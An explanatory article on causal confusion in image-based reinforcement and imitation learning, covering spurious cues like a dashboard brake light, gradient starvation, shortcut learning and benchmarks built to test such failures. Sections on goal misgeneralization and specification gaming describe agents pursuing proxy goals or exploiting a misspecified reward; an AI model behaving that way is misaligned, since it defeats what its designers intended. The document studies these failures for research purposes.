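# Causal confusion in visual reinforcement learning: how agents learn misleading visual cues, and how benchmarks and training methods address it

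## What is causal confusion in an agent that acts from images?

Causal confusion occurs when a machine learning system that has learned to make decisions relies on something that accompanies the right decision but doesn't determine it. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks reproduce the driver's recorded actions with little error, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the indicator light is already on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

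In this literature, an agent is a system that receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. The observation may be a camera image or a video game frame. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. Many tasks also give the agent a reward after each action, which is a number that scores the action. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is at most 1.

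Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train a policy. The network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from the observation, without using a reward. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy to maximise expected return. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience, so a change in the policy changes the data it learns from next. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps (observation, action, reward, next observation) and cannot try other actions to see their results.

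Suppose a recording lasts one minute at ten frames a second, the driver brakes once for five seconds, and the brake light in each frame shows the state of the pedal one frame earlier. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" agrees with the driver on 99.7 per cent of the 600 frames. It is wrong only on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after the driver lets go, when the light is still on. But if the rule controls the car, the light starts off, so the policy doesn't press the pedal, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. A causally confused policy can therefore have a very low open-loop loss, which is its prediction error on recorded data, and still earn a terrible closed-loop return, which is the reward it gets when it acts and meets the results of its own actions.

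### Causes, correlates and interventions

A causal feature is a part of the observation that determines which action is right or what reward follows, such as the pedestrian in front of the car. A nuisance feature does not affect which action is right, though it may correlate with it, as the brake light does. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a nuisance feature and the right action or reward that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Despite its name, the link is real in the data. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues point out that a policy built on such a link would generalise well to new recordings of the same expert.

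Links of this kind often come from a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this correlation as spurious when neither of the two variables acts directly on the other. In the car example, the confounder is the situation a moment earlier. A pedestrian stepped out, so the driver pressed the brake, which lit the lamp. The driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. De Haan and colleagues accordingly treat the previous observation and previous action together as the confounder, while the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard itself as the confounder. The thesis also loosely calls the lamp a confounding variable, though strictly the lamp is the nuisance feature and the hazard is the common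 cause.

One can test whether a feature matters by intervening on it, which means setting it to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it, and then watching what changes. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use a farmer's sprinkler to explain how intervening differs from observing. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Seeing the sprinkler on is therefore evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but switching it on by hand is evidence about neither. In the usual notation, p(S | D) is the probability of S among cases where D happened to occur, and p(S | do(D)) is the probability of S when someone brings D about.

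In the one-minute recording, the brake light is on in 50 frames and the driver is braking in 49 of them, so p(brake | light on) is 0.98. If a mechanic rewired the lamp to stay on throughout, a driver who watches the road would still brake in 50 of the 600 frames, so p(brake | do(light on)) is about 0.08. Wiring the lamp to stay off would give the same probability. Only the intervention shows that the lamp has no effect on the driver. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets all such interventional probabilities right must also have the right causal graph, meaning the right list of features that the expert's action depends on.

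A policy that relies on a nuisance feature can fail under a correlation shift, a change between training and test in how that feature correlates with the causal features. The correlation may vanish, become random or reverse. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) imagine a self-driving car trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars, then moved to a place where they do not. Ding and colleagues give the example of traffic that is heavy by day and light at night because human activity follows the sun. A policy that has learned this correlation may fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night. Both examples involve a change in the environment, but the brake-light correlation breaks as soon as the policy takes control, because the light used to respond to the driver's braking and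 now responds to the policy's own output.

The same definitions apply when the agent learns from reward instead of copying an expert. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that observes two independent events, X and Y, whenever it receives a reward. Only Y causes the reward, but the agent may attribute it to X and Y jointly, and then do badly when X and the reward no longer occur together. Ordinary training does not rule this out, because standard reinforcement learning agents "exploit any feature correlated with reward", causal or not (*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

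### Why images make the problem worse

An agent that acts from images receives a grid of pixel values. The first part of the network, the encoder, compresses this grid into a much shorter vector of numbers called the representation, and the policy chooses its action from that vector. An engineer who suspects the brake light is misleading the car can't remove it by deleting a column, as they could if the input were a table with one column for each feature. De Haan and colleagues' formal account assumes that each entry of the observation stands for one factor of the scene. Raw pixels don't satisfy that assumption, since no single pixel represents the pedestrian. The camera also records whatever is in view, without anyone choosing which items belong in the input.

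Masking part of an image works when the misleading feature occupies its own region, as the dashboard does. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), a study of robot policies, divides an image into the robot's own arm and gripper, the objects and supports that matter to the task, and a remaining nuisance region. The division depends on the instruction. A mug that matters when the robot has to pick it up may be clutter when the robot has to close a drawer, so a single fixed mask won't work for every task.

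A mask cannot separate features that share the same pixels. Dunion and colleagues consider an object whose size determines the best action and whose colour was correlated with size during training. Because each attribute predicts the other, the encoder may represent both with one number. If the agent then sees a familiar size in an unfamiliar colour, that number changes, and the policy acts wrongly even though it had already learned what to do with an object of that size.

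Gupta and colleagues add that it is hard to recover the true causal factors from an image and work out how they interact. Neural networks more easily find shortcuts, such as recognising an object from the background it usually appears against.

### Distraction, misspecified reward and overfitting

Causal confusion is different from visual distraction, which researchers in vision-based control write about a great deal. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) defines visual distractions as variations in the input that are irrelevant to the task, such as random object colours or a video playing behind a simulated robot. A distractor varies independently of the task, so it carries no information about the right action and a policy gains no lasting benefit from relying on it. Distractors can still do harm, for example by using up a model's limited capacity. *Distractor-Robust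 Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that learn a model of their surroundings by reconstructing each image. Training rewards such a model as much for reproducing the leaves on a tree as for reproducing the traffic lights, so the model devotes capacity to the leaves.

The brake light is a different problem because it carries information, and a network can lower its training loss by using it. A method that copes with moving backgrounds may therefore not reduce causal confusion. Dunion and colleagues argue that earlier techniques designed to ignore distractors "do not prevent the encoding of spurious correlations". The two problems can overlap, because a random background in a small data set can correlate with the reward by chance. Some authors also use "distractor" for correlated features.

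A wrongly specified reward is a mistake by the designer. If a car is rewarded only for speed, it is doing what it was rewarded for when it runs red lights. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call this specification gaming and contrast it with cases where the specification is correct but the system still pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a practical way to tell the two apart by scoring the misbehaving agent with the reward function from training. The score is high if the reward was misspecified and low if the agent learned to follow the wrong feature. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a game level in training scores low when the coin is elsewhere and the agent runs past it. Goal misgeneralization is narrower than causal confusion because it requires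 the agent to stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Causal confusion can lead to goal misgeneralization or to plain incompetence, as with the car that never brakes.

The score test stops working when the reward is itself learned. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of behaviours and a network learns a reward function from their choices. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) discusses a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded behaviour is in front of the face, where "further towards the mouth" and "further back" are the same direction. A reward network that learns to favour "further back" will rate a spoon behind the patient's head above a spoon at the mouth. A robot that follows this reward scores high on it, so the problem looks like misspecification when only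 the policy is examined, but the cause is that the reward network is causally confused.

Ordinary overfitting means that a network has fitted the particular examples it saw and does worse on new ones from the same source. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for instance, draws a video game's training and test levels from one distribution and measures overfitting as the gap in performance between them. The natural remedy is to train on more levels. A causally confused policy can pass this kind of test. The brake-light rule would fit a new recording of the same driver as well as it fit the old one, and a thousand more hours of driving wouldn't correct it, because the light would accompany braking as often as before. The policy needs examples where the light is on but there is no need to brake, or where the light is off and there is. De Haan and colleagues wrote in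 the workshop version that the failure is not standard overfitting, since it appears even when the networks with and without the extra information reach the same training error.

Causal confusion and overfitting can overlap. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the rules of a task fixed and varies only how it looks. In a side-scrolling game, the clouds slide backwards as the character moves forwards, so their position tracks progress through the level. An agent trained on only a few levels can learn to choose its actions from this scenery, which will look different in a new level. This is overfitting because the agent does worse on new levels from the same distribution than on its training levels, and it is also causal confusion because the agent relies on a correlated feature that has no bearing on the right action.

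### Where the term came from

Before causal confusion had a name, driving studies had found that giving a cloned policy more information about the past made it drive worse, but the researchers had not traced this result to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues collected these studies. They used the term in the 2018 workshop paper and in the title of the full 2019 paper, whose text mostly says "causal misidentification". *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two named forms of causal confusion from earlier work. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that can read its own speed learns to treat being stopped as a reason to stay stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that sees past observations repeats its last action. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from long histories, treats "copycat problem" and "causal confusion" as synonyms. This is too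 narrow, because causal confusion can also come from a misleading background, which has nothing to do with repeating an action.

The term "causal confusion" moved from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (2021), Lyle, Zhang and colleagues applied it to agents that gather their own experience, and noted that, contrary to a popular belief, such agents are not immune to the problem. Tien and colleagues applied the term to learned rewards in 2022, and Gupta and colleagues applied it to offline reinforcement learning from images in 2023. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

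*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites earlier work that denied there was a separate causal problem and blamed covariate shift driven by feedback. In this kind of shift, the policy's own actions carry it into situations the expert seldom met, where its predictions are poor. The two explanations overlap, since de Haan and colleagues present causal confusion as a frequent reason why such a shift does damage. But the remedy for covariate shift is to collect expert actions in the situations the policy reaches, while the remedy for causal confusion is to work out which features the expert was responding to.

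## Why does training settle on a feature that does not cause the reward?

Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the right action or the reward, causal or not. The policy is especially likely to rely on a non-causal feature if the network can extract it from the image more easily than the causal one.

### How a nuisance feature comes to predict the reward

Three causal structures can produce the correlation. In the graphs below, an arrow from A to B means that A influences B.

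One reason is that the feature and the right action can share a common cause. For example, if traffic is heavier during the day, the time of day affects both the right driving speed, through traffic, and the brightness of the image. Brightness then predicts the right speed without influencing it. Ding and colleagues tested their remedy for this structure only on short lists of numbers, so their results don't show how an image encoder would handle it.

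In recorded data, a common cause may influence both the action and the reward without appearing in the observation. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is gravely ill. Severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment also affects the outcome. Let s be the recorded information about the patient, a the treatment, u the severity and R the outcome. The average outcome in the records is Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a), but under an intervention that sets the treatment it is Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s). These averages differ because treated patients are sicker than average, so a system that fits the records can rate a helpful treatment as harmful.

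A cue can also be an effect of the agent's own actions. In a navigation task from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), the agent stops when it reaches the goal, and the water becomes calm whenever the agent stops, at the goal or anywhere else. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. One version of the task adds random obstacles that halt the agent elsewhere, so the data also contain calm water without success. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applies the brake-light example to a learned reward, which ends up giving higher reward to braking when the indicator is already on.

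*Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term policy confounding for cases where the policy helps create the correlation. An agent that keeps to one route can tell how far along it is from a timer, its own posture or its last few actions. These cues may no longer work when it takes another route.

Finally, the data may cover only some combinations of features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The causal graph is cheese → reward, with no arrow from the corner. The cheese and the corner coincided only because of how the levels were chosen. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This case differs from recorded traffic, even if one calls the level designer a common cause, because the designer can generate the missing levels but nobody recording traffic can change when the sun sets.

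### A cue that is right 98 per cent of the time

A hypothetical driving policy chooses in each frame whether to brake or drive on. The right choice depends only on whether a pedestrian is in the road. A lamp's state matches the right choice in 98 per cent of the training frames, about the same proportion as in a traffic game built by Gupta and colleagues.

A policy that follows the lamp is 98 per cent accurate in training. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent if the lamp comes on at random half the time, and to 2 per cent if the lamp's on and off states are swapped. A policy that follows the pedestrian is 100 per cent accurate in all three conditions, but in training it scores only two points higher than the policy that follows the lamp.

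Networks usually update their weights once per small batch. A random batch of 64 frames contains 64 × 0.02 = 1.28 conflicting frames on average, but about 27% of batches (0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27) contain none and so provide no evidence against the lamp.

The other updates also have less effect once the network has learned to use the lamp. An undecided network gives each action a probability of 0.5, so its average cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it learns to follow the lamp with 98 per cent confidence, the loss falls to about 0.10. This is a reduction of 86 per cent, and learning to use the pedestrian can reduce only the loss that remains.

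A network with only two weights illustrates this. Let c stand for the pedestrian and n for the lamp, each +1 for "brake" and −1 for "drive on", and let the network score braking by w₁c + w₂n. Training raises w₁ at a rate proportional to the average probability that the network gives to the wrong action. That probability starts at 0.5. Once the network follows the lamp, it is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04, so w₁ grows about a thirteenth as fast. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Because w₁ keeps growing, very long training would eventually make this network follow the pedestrian, but an engineer who stops when the loss seems to level off will probably stop too soon.

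### When the data can identify the causal feature

The conflicting frames are enough in principle to show that the lamp is an imperfect cue, since only the pedestrian predicts the right action in every frame. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a version of this for linear regression. To measure reliance on a background, they take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and calculate how much the model's output still varies with the original label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the expected value of this measure is zero.

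Adding the common penalty on squared weights makes the model rely on the background. If two inputs are nearly identical, a weight of ½ on each gives almost the same output as a weight of 1 on one of them, at half the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore tend to choose a strength that makes the model use the background.

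In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how a reinforcement learning agent can score almost perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong goal. They consider a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, that call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. If the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has an average return at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return may therefore produce that policy if α is no larger than ε.

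The theorem proves only that this can happen, but their experiments show that it does. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents followed the proxy until the two goals differed in about 10 per cent of levels in two of the environments, and in about 1 per cent in a third. These agents saw grids of yes-or-no values, which are much easier to read than camera images. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in a different game, so there is no single safe proportion.

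In all these cases the data contain the information the agent needs, but optimisation is an obstacle to learning it. Gupta and colleagues suggest the same about offline reinforcement learning. In their traffic game, agents needed four times as many training steps when the cue was visible.

If the lamp agreed with the pedestrian in every frame, no amount of the same data could separate them. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights with the same sum would give the same output on every frame, and therefore the same loss. Bombari and Mondelli's analysis does not apply in this case either, because it requires the spurious feature to retain some variation once the core feature is known. In the simplest case that variation is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two features, so it is zero when they are perfectly correlated. For a lamp with 98 per cent agreement, ρ is 0.96 if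 both actions are equally common, which leaves a variation of about 0.08.

Which feature the network settles on may depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, apparently following colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most went to the gem. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem.

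Their explanation is that a digital image stores yellow as red plus green, and each agent had learned to detect the goal mainly through one of those channels. An agent that relies on the red channel barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variance unexplained.

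### Observational overfitting

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for reliance on cues that differ between levels, such as the sliding clouds. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

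In their formal model, the observation is h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the underlying state of the game. The function f produces what looks the same in every level, such as the monsters, g_θ produces the scenery of level θ, and h combines them into one image. In a linear control task with a single training level, the agent can compute the best action from f(s), from g_θ(s) or from any weighted mix of the two. All these options earn the same reward in that level, but the scenery changes in a new level, and the part of the policy that depends on it gives the wrong action.

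Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-step version of the task, gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the scenery component. In the full linear task, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery dimensions. This matters especially for images, where irrelevant pixels can vastly outnumber relevant ones. Training on more levels weakens this kind of cue, because the same way of using the scenery no longer fits every level.

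### Why networks learn the easier feature first

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made images containing a circle and a square at random positions, where the colour of each shape predicted the class. A standard image network relied on the larger shape more than an ideal classifier would, even when the larger shape was less predictive.

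A large or bright feature has an advantage because it moves the network's output further for the same change in the weights. In the two-weight example, suppose the lamp's input is ten times as large as the other input. Each update to its weight is ten times as big, and each unit of weight has ten times the effect on the output, so the lamp's influence initially grows 100 times as fast.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) varies the brightness of a spurious pixel added to images of handwritten digits. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, relied mainly on the digit when the pixel was dim and on the pixel once it was bright enough. Muon, a newer procedure that learns features at more even rates, did worse than stochastic gradient descent with the dim pixel and better with the bright one.

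A fixed position should also make a feature easier to learn. A dashboard lamp always falls on the same pixels, but a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere, so the network has to learn to detect pedestrians across much of the image. The Sonic scoreboard is consistent with this explanation, but Song and colleagues did not test the effect of movement by itself, so the evidence is less direct than it is for size and brightness.

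Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse learning speed with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a sum of fixed patterns. The error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn. Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, patterns shared by large groups of training samples have larger eigenvalues. If the samples within each group vary, these patterns also have more influence after training has converged, so an easy cue can keep its early advantage.

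Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased, but that a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. This is compatible with Lim and colleagues' result, because Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly a feature appears in the input, whereas Lim and colleagues varied how many samples share it.

In the model that Fazla and Hashemi (2026) present in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the causal one if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and causal features and α is the fraction of samples in which they agree. If they agree in 98 per cent of samples, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4 per cent stronger than the causal one to meet this condition. For a time, the network then leans towards the wrong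 answer on samples where the features conflict, whereas an untrained network would guess.

With more data, training can settle on the causal feature instead. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of that description is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of samples, and D is the average number of extra bits per sample needed to correct the predictor's errors. A simple cue has a lower L but the causal feature has a lower D, so the causal feature gives the shorter description once N is large enough.

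In the lamp example, following the pedestrian saves about 0.14 bits per frame. If a pedestrian detector takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the lamp rule, training switches to the detector at about 71,000 frames. With perfect correlation, the saving is zero and training never switches. More footage of the same driver would not change the proportion of frames that contradict a brake light, but it would increase their number, and on this account enough of them could cause the switch.

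Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits. The data set sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. With still more data, however, networks switched from the digit's shape to a complicated watermark that predicted the label better in training but could fail elsewhere.

The bias towards easy features also depends on the network's design. In a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that on similar images, changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, could make a network rely on either half. But with enough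 training, the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features.

A network can also encode a feature without using it in its output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and finds that networks encode the photograph internally, so it might be possible to correct a policy without retraining its whole encoder.

Simplicity may not be the underlying cause either. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks are biased towards disproportionately frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The lamp is both simple and frequent, so it is consistent with both explanations.

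### From classifying images to controlling an agent

Most of the evidence on easy features comes from image classification. It applies most directly to behavioural cloning, which also learns to predict recorded answers from images. It applies less directly to reinforcement learning, where the agent's data may change as its policy changes, and a reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it. Learning speeds calculated for a fixed set of labelled images may therefore not hold for reinforcement learning.

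Advice about network architecture can't simply be copied from classification to control. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper classifiers relied more on the shortcut, while Song and colleagues found that extra depth often reduced observational overfitting in control tasks. These findings don't strictly conflict, since the cue in the control tasks changed from level to level.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained pixel-based agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents generally relied on shape more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues appeared to find in their maze. Which feature is easier to learn therefore seems to depend on the details of the task and the images.

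Brown and Young also trained some agents on a second object after the first. The agents continued to pursue features of the first object even when the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned much less about the second object's new feature than when the objects shared nothing. This resembles gradient starvation in the lamp example. Reversing the order of the two stages could also significantly change what the agents pursued. A cue learned early can therefore limit how much an agent learns about a causal feature that becomes informative only later in training.

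## How is a benchmark for misleading visual cues built, and do moving backgrounds test the same thing?

To test whether a policy relies on a misleading cue, researchers need a task in which they can separate the cue from the causal feature. Recordings of ordinary driving don't allow this, because the brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Researchers therefore usually add their own cue by drawing a nuisance feature into the image and setting how often it agrees with the causal feature in the training data. They train one agent on these data and a control agent on data without the correlation, then test both with the cue removed, randomized or reversed.

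Traffic-World, a grid game by Gupta and colleagues, follows most of this recipe. The agent drives behind other vehicles and must stop at a red light. A tile in the top left corner of the picture turns yellow whenever the vehicle ahead cannot move, like a brake light. An agent that watches only the tile takes the best action at 98 per cent of the recorded steps.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

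The designer has to know how the chosen feature affects the right action, because an agent that uses a helpful feature has made no mistake. Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks. In four of them, the correlation links something relevant to something irrelevant, such as traffic to daylight. In the other four, it links two things that both matter, such as the positions of a door and its handle. A robot that ignored the handle could not open the door, so a method that only discards inputs won't help. The door task tests whether an agent treats the two causal features as separate or mistakenly infers one position from the other.

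The cue also has to be visible in the images the network trains on. Many visual agents train on randomly cropped copies of each image, and a crop can cut off a small tile at the edge. An agent that seldom saw the cue in training would pass the test without showing that it can ignore a misleading cue. Networks also learn large, bright features more easily, so a result for a faint cue may not hold for a bright one.

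The strength of the correlation between the cue and the causal feature determines what the test can measure. If the two agree in every training frame, the test shows only which one the network tends to use. If they agree weakly, the network gains little by using the cue. In Gupta and colleagues' Maze data, the goal is in the top right corner in 6,000 episodes and in a random place in 200, so about 3 per cent of the episodes can distinguish the goal from the corner. Testing several correlation strengths would show where an agent switches from one feature to the other.

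Without a control agent, researchers can't tell whether a low test score comes from the misleading cue, a hard game, a weak learning algorithm, or an altered picture that simply looks strange. Gupta and colleagues drew the previous action on the screen of 20 Atari video games and trained agents with the same offline algorithm, with and without this cue. Agents showed this kind of causal confusion in only a few of the games. If the researchers had trained only agents that saw the cue, they could have wrongly blamed it for any poor score in the other games.

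For the same reason, a benchmark has to report the score before the correlation shift. Ding and colleagues scaled their returns so that a standard agent scores 1.00 in its training environment. On the door task, this agent's score fell to 0.08 when the test changed the correlation between the door and handle positions. A method called DBC scored 0.01 both before and after the shift, so its score was stable because it had never learned the task.

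The designer can remove the correlation from the control agent's data in two ways. Gupta and colleagues left the cue out of the images. The designer can also keep the cue visible and set it at random, which is a stricter comparison because both agents then see the same clutter. Suppose agents trained with a correlated cue score 95 when the cue is intact and 40 when it is reversed, while agents trained with a random cue score 90 and 85 in the same two tests. Reversing the cue lowers the first group's score by 55 points and the second group's by 5, so about 50 points of the first group's loss come from the correlation in training and the rest from the unusual look of the test.

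Test cases must make the cue and the causal feature call for different actions, which cases sampled like the training data seldom do. In the Maze task, Gupta and colleagues note, such a test would have shown the reward levelling off after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, because nearly every goal would have been in the familiar corner. For Traffic-World they wrote four cases and averaged the reward over them:

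- The road is clear and the light is green, but the tile is yellow.
- The road is clear and the light is red, but the tile is grey.
- The light turns red just as the agent reaches the front of the queue.
- The light stays green throughout, as in most of the training data.

An agent that obeyed only the tile should fail the first three cases and pass the fourth.

Each way of breaking the correlation has a drawback. Removing the cue can produce a picture unlike any in training, so the agent may fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Randomizing the cue avoids this, but a cue with two states will still be right about half the time, which hides part of the agent's reliance on it. Reversing the cue gives the clearest contrast, but only works if the cue has an opposite.

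The researcher should also check that the agent is still competent. In the Maze task, agents that missed randomly placed goals could still reach the top right corner of hard mazes, so they had learned to navigate and were wrong only about where to go.

Gupta and colleagues kept training until the reward in their tailored tests stopped rising. Their results therefore show whether an agent can eventually overcome the cue, but not how confused it would have been if training had stopped earlier.

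The table lists the main benchmarks with planted cues.

| Benchmark | Misleading cue | What it accompanies in training | How the test breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded Atari, by de Haan and colleagues | The previous action, drawn on the screen | The expert's next action | The agent plays, so the screen shows its own last action |
| Traffic-World, by Gupta and colleagues | A yellow tile in the corner | A blocked vehicle ahead, and so the need to wait | The tile is yellow on a clear road, or grey at a red light |
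| Maze mixture, by Gupta and colleagues | The top right corner | The goal | The goal can be anywhere |
| Colour-correlated control tasks, by Dunion and colleagues | An object's colour | A property that affects control, such as its size | Colours and sizes occur in new pairings |
| CARLA driving and Robosuite robot-arm tasks, by Ding and colleagues | For example, daylight, or the position of a door | Heavy traffic, or the position of the door's handle | The two occur in new pairings |
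| Altered Atari games | For example, the opponent's paddle in Pong | The position of the ball | The opponent's paddle stops following the ball |

### Benchmarks with moving backgrounds

Many standard benchmarks for visual control instead use distractors, which vary independently of the task. The Distracting Control Suite, by Stone and colleagues, builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged body walk or swinging a pole upright. Its distractors are changes to the background, the camera position and the colours of the objects, while the physics stays the same.

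A number β between 0 and 1 sets the size of the camera and colour changes. The camera can move through angles of up to πβ/2 radians, and each colour channel can differ from its original value by up to β. The easy level uses four background videos and β = 0.1, which limits the camera angle to 9 degrees. The medium level uses eight videos and β = 0.2, which raises the limit to 18 degrees. In the static setting, the program draws the changes at random once per episode. In the dynamic setting, the camera drifts, the colours shift from frame to frame and the video plays.

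Stone and colleagues trained several agents for 500,000 steps on six tasks, each with a maximum return of 1,000. Without distractors, the best method averaged 836. The best average fell to 343 with the easy dynamic distractors and to 103 with the medium ones. The medium score was barely higher than that of an agent whose camera faced backwards and showed nothing relevant.

The distractors did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. At the medium dynamic level, one agent kept 52 per cent of its clean score when only the camera moved, 91 per cent when only the colours changed and 83 per cent when only the background moved. If the effects had been independent, it would have kept 39 per cent with all three present, but it kept only 13 per cent.

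*DMC-VB* (2024), by Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, extends this kind of test to agents that learn from recordings. The researchers trained demonstrators that could read the simulator's true state, such as joint angles and speeds. They then recorded demonstrators of different skill levels for a million steps per data set, storing the image and the true state at each step. An agent cloned from the true states never sees the distractors, so its score is a ceiling for agents cloned from images. The backgrounds show falling synthetic objects, and the test uses new distractors of the same kind.

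Behavioural cloning from expert recordings earned the following average returns.

| Simulated body | Cloned from true states | From images, no distractors | From images, static distractors | From images, moving distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

With moving distractors, agents cloned from a mediocre demonstrator outscored agents cloned from an expert on two of the three bodies, the cheetah (417 to 329) and the humanoid (238 to 82). Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations in the mediocre demonstrator's recordings, which makes the agent less likely to encounter an unfamiliar one. If they are right, much of the performance loss comes from covariate shift, which can occur without a misleading cue.

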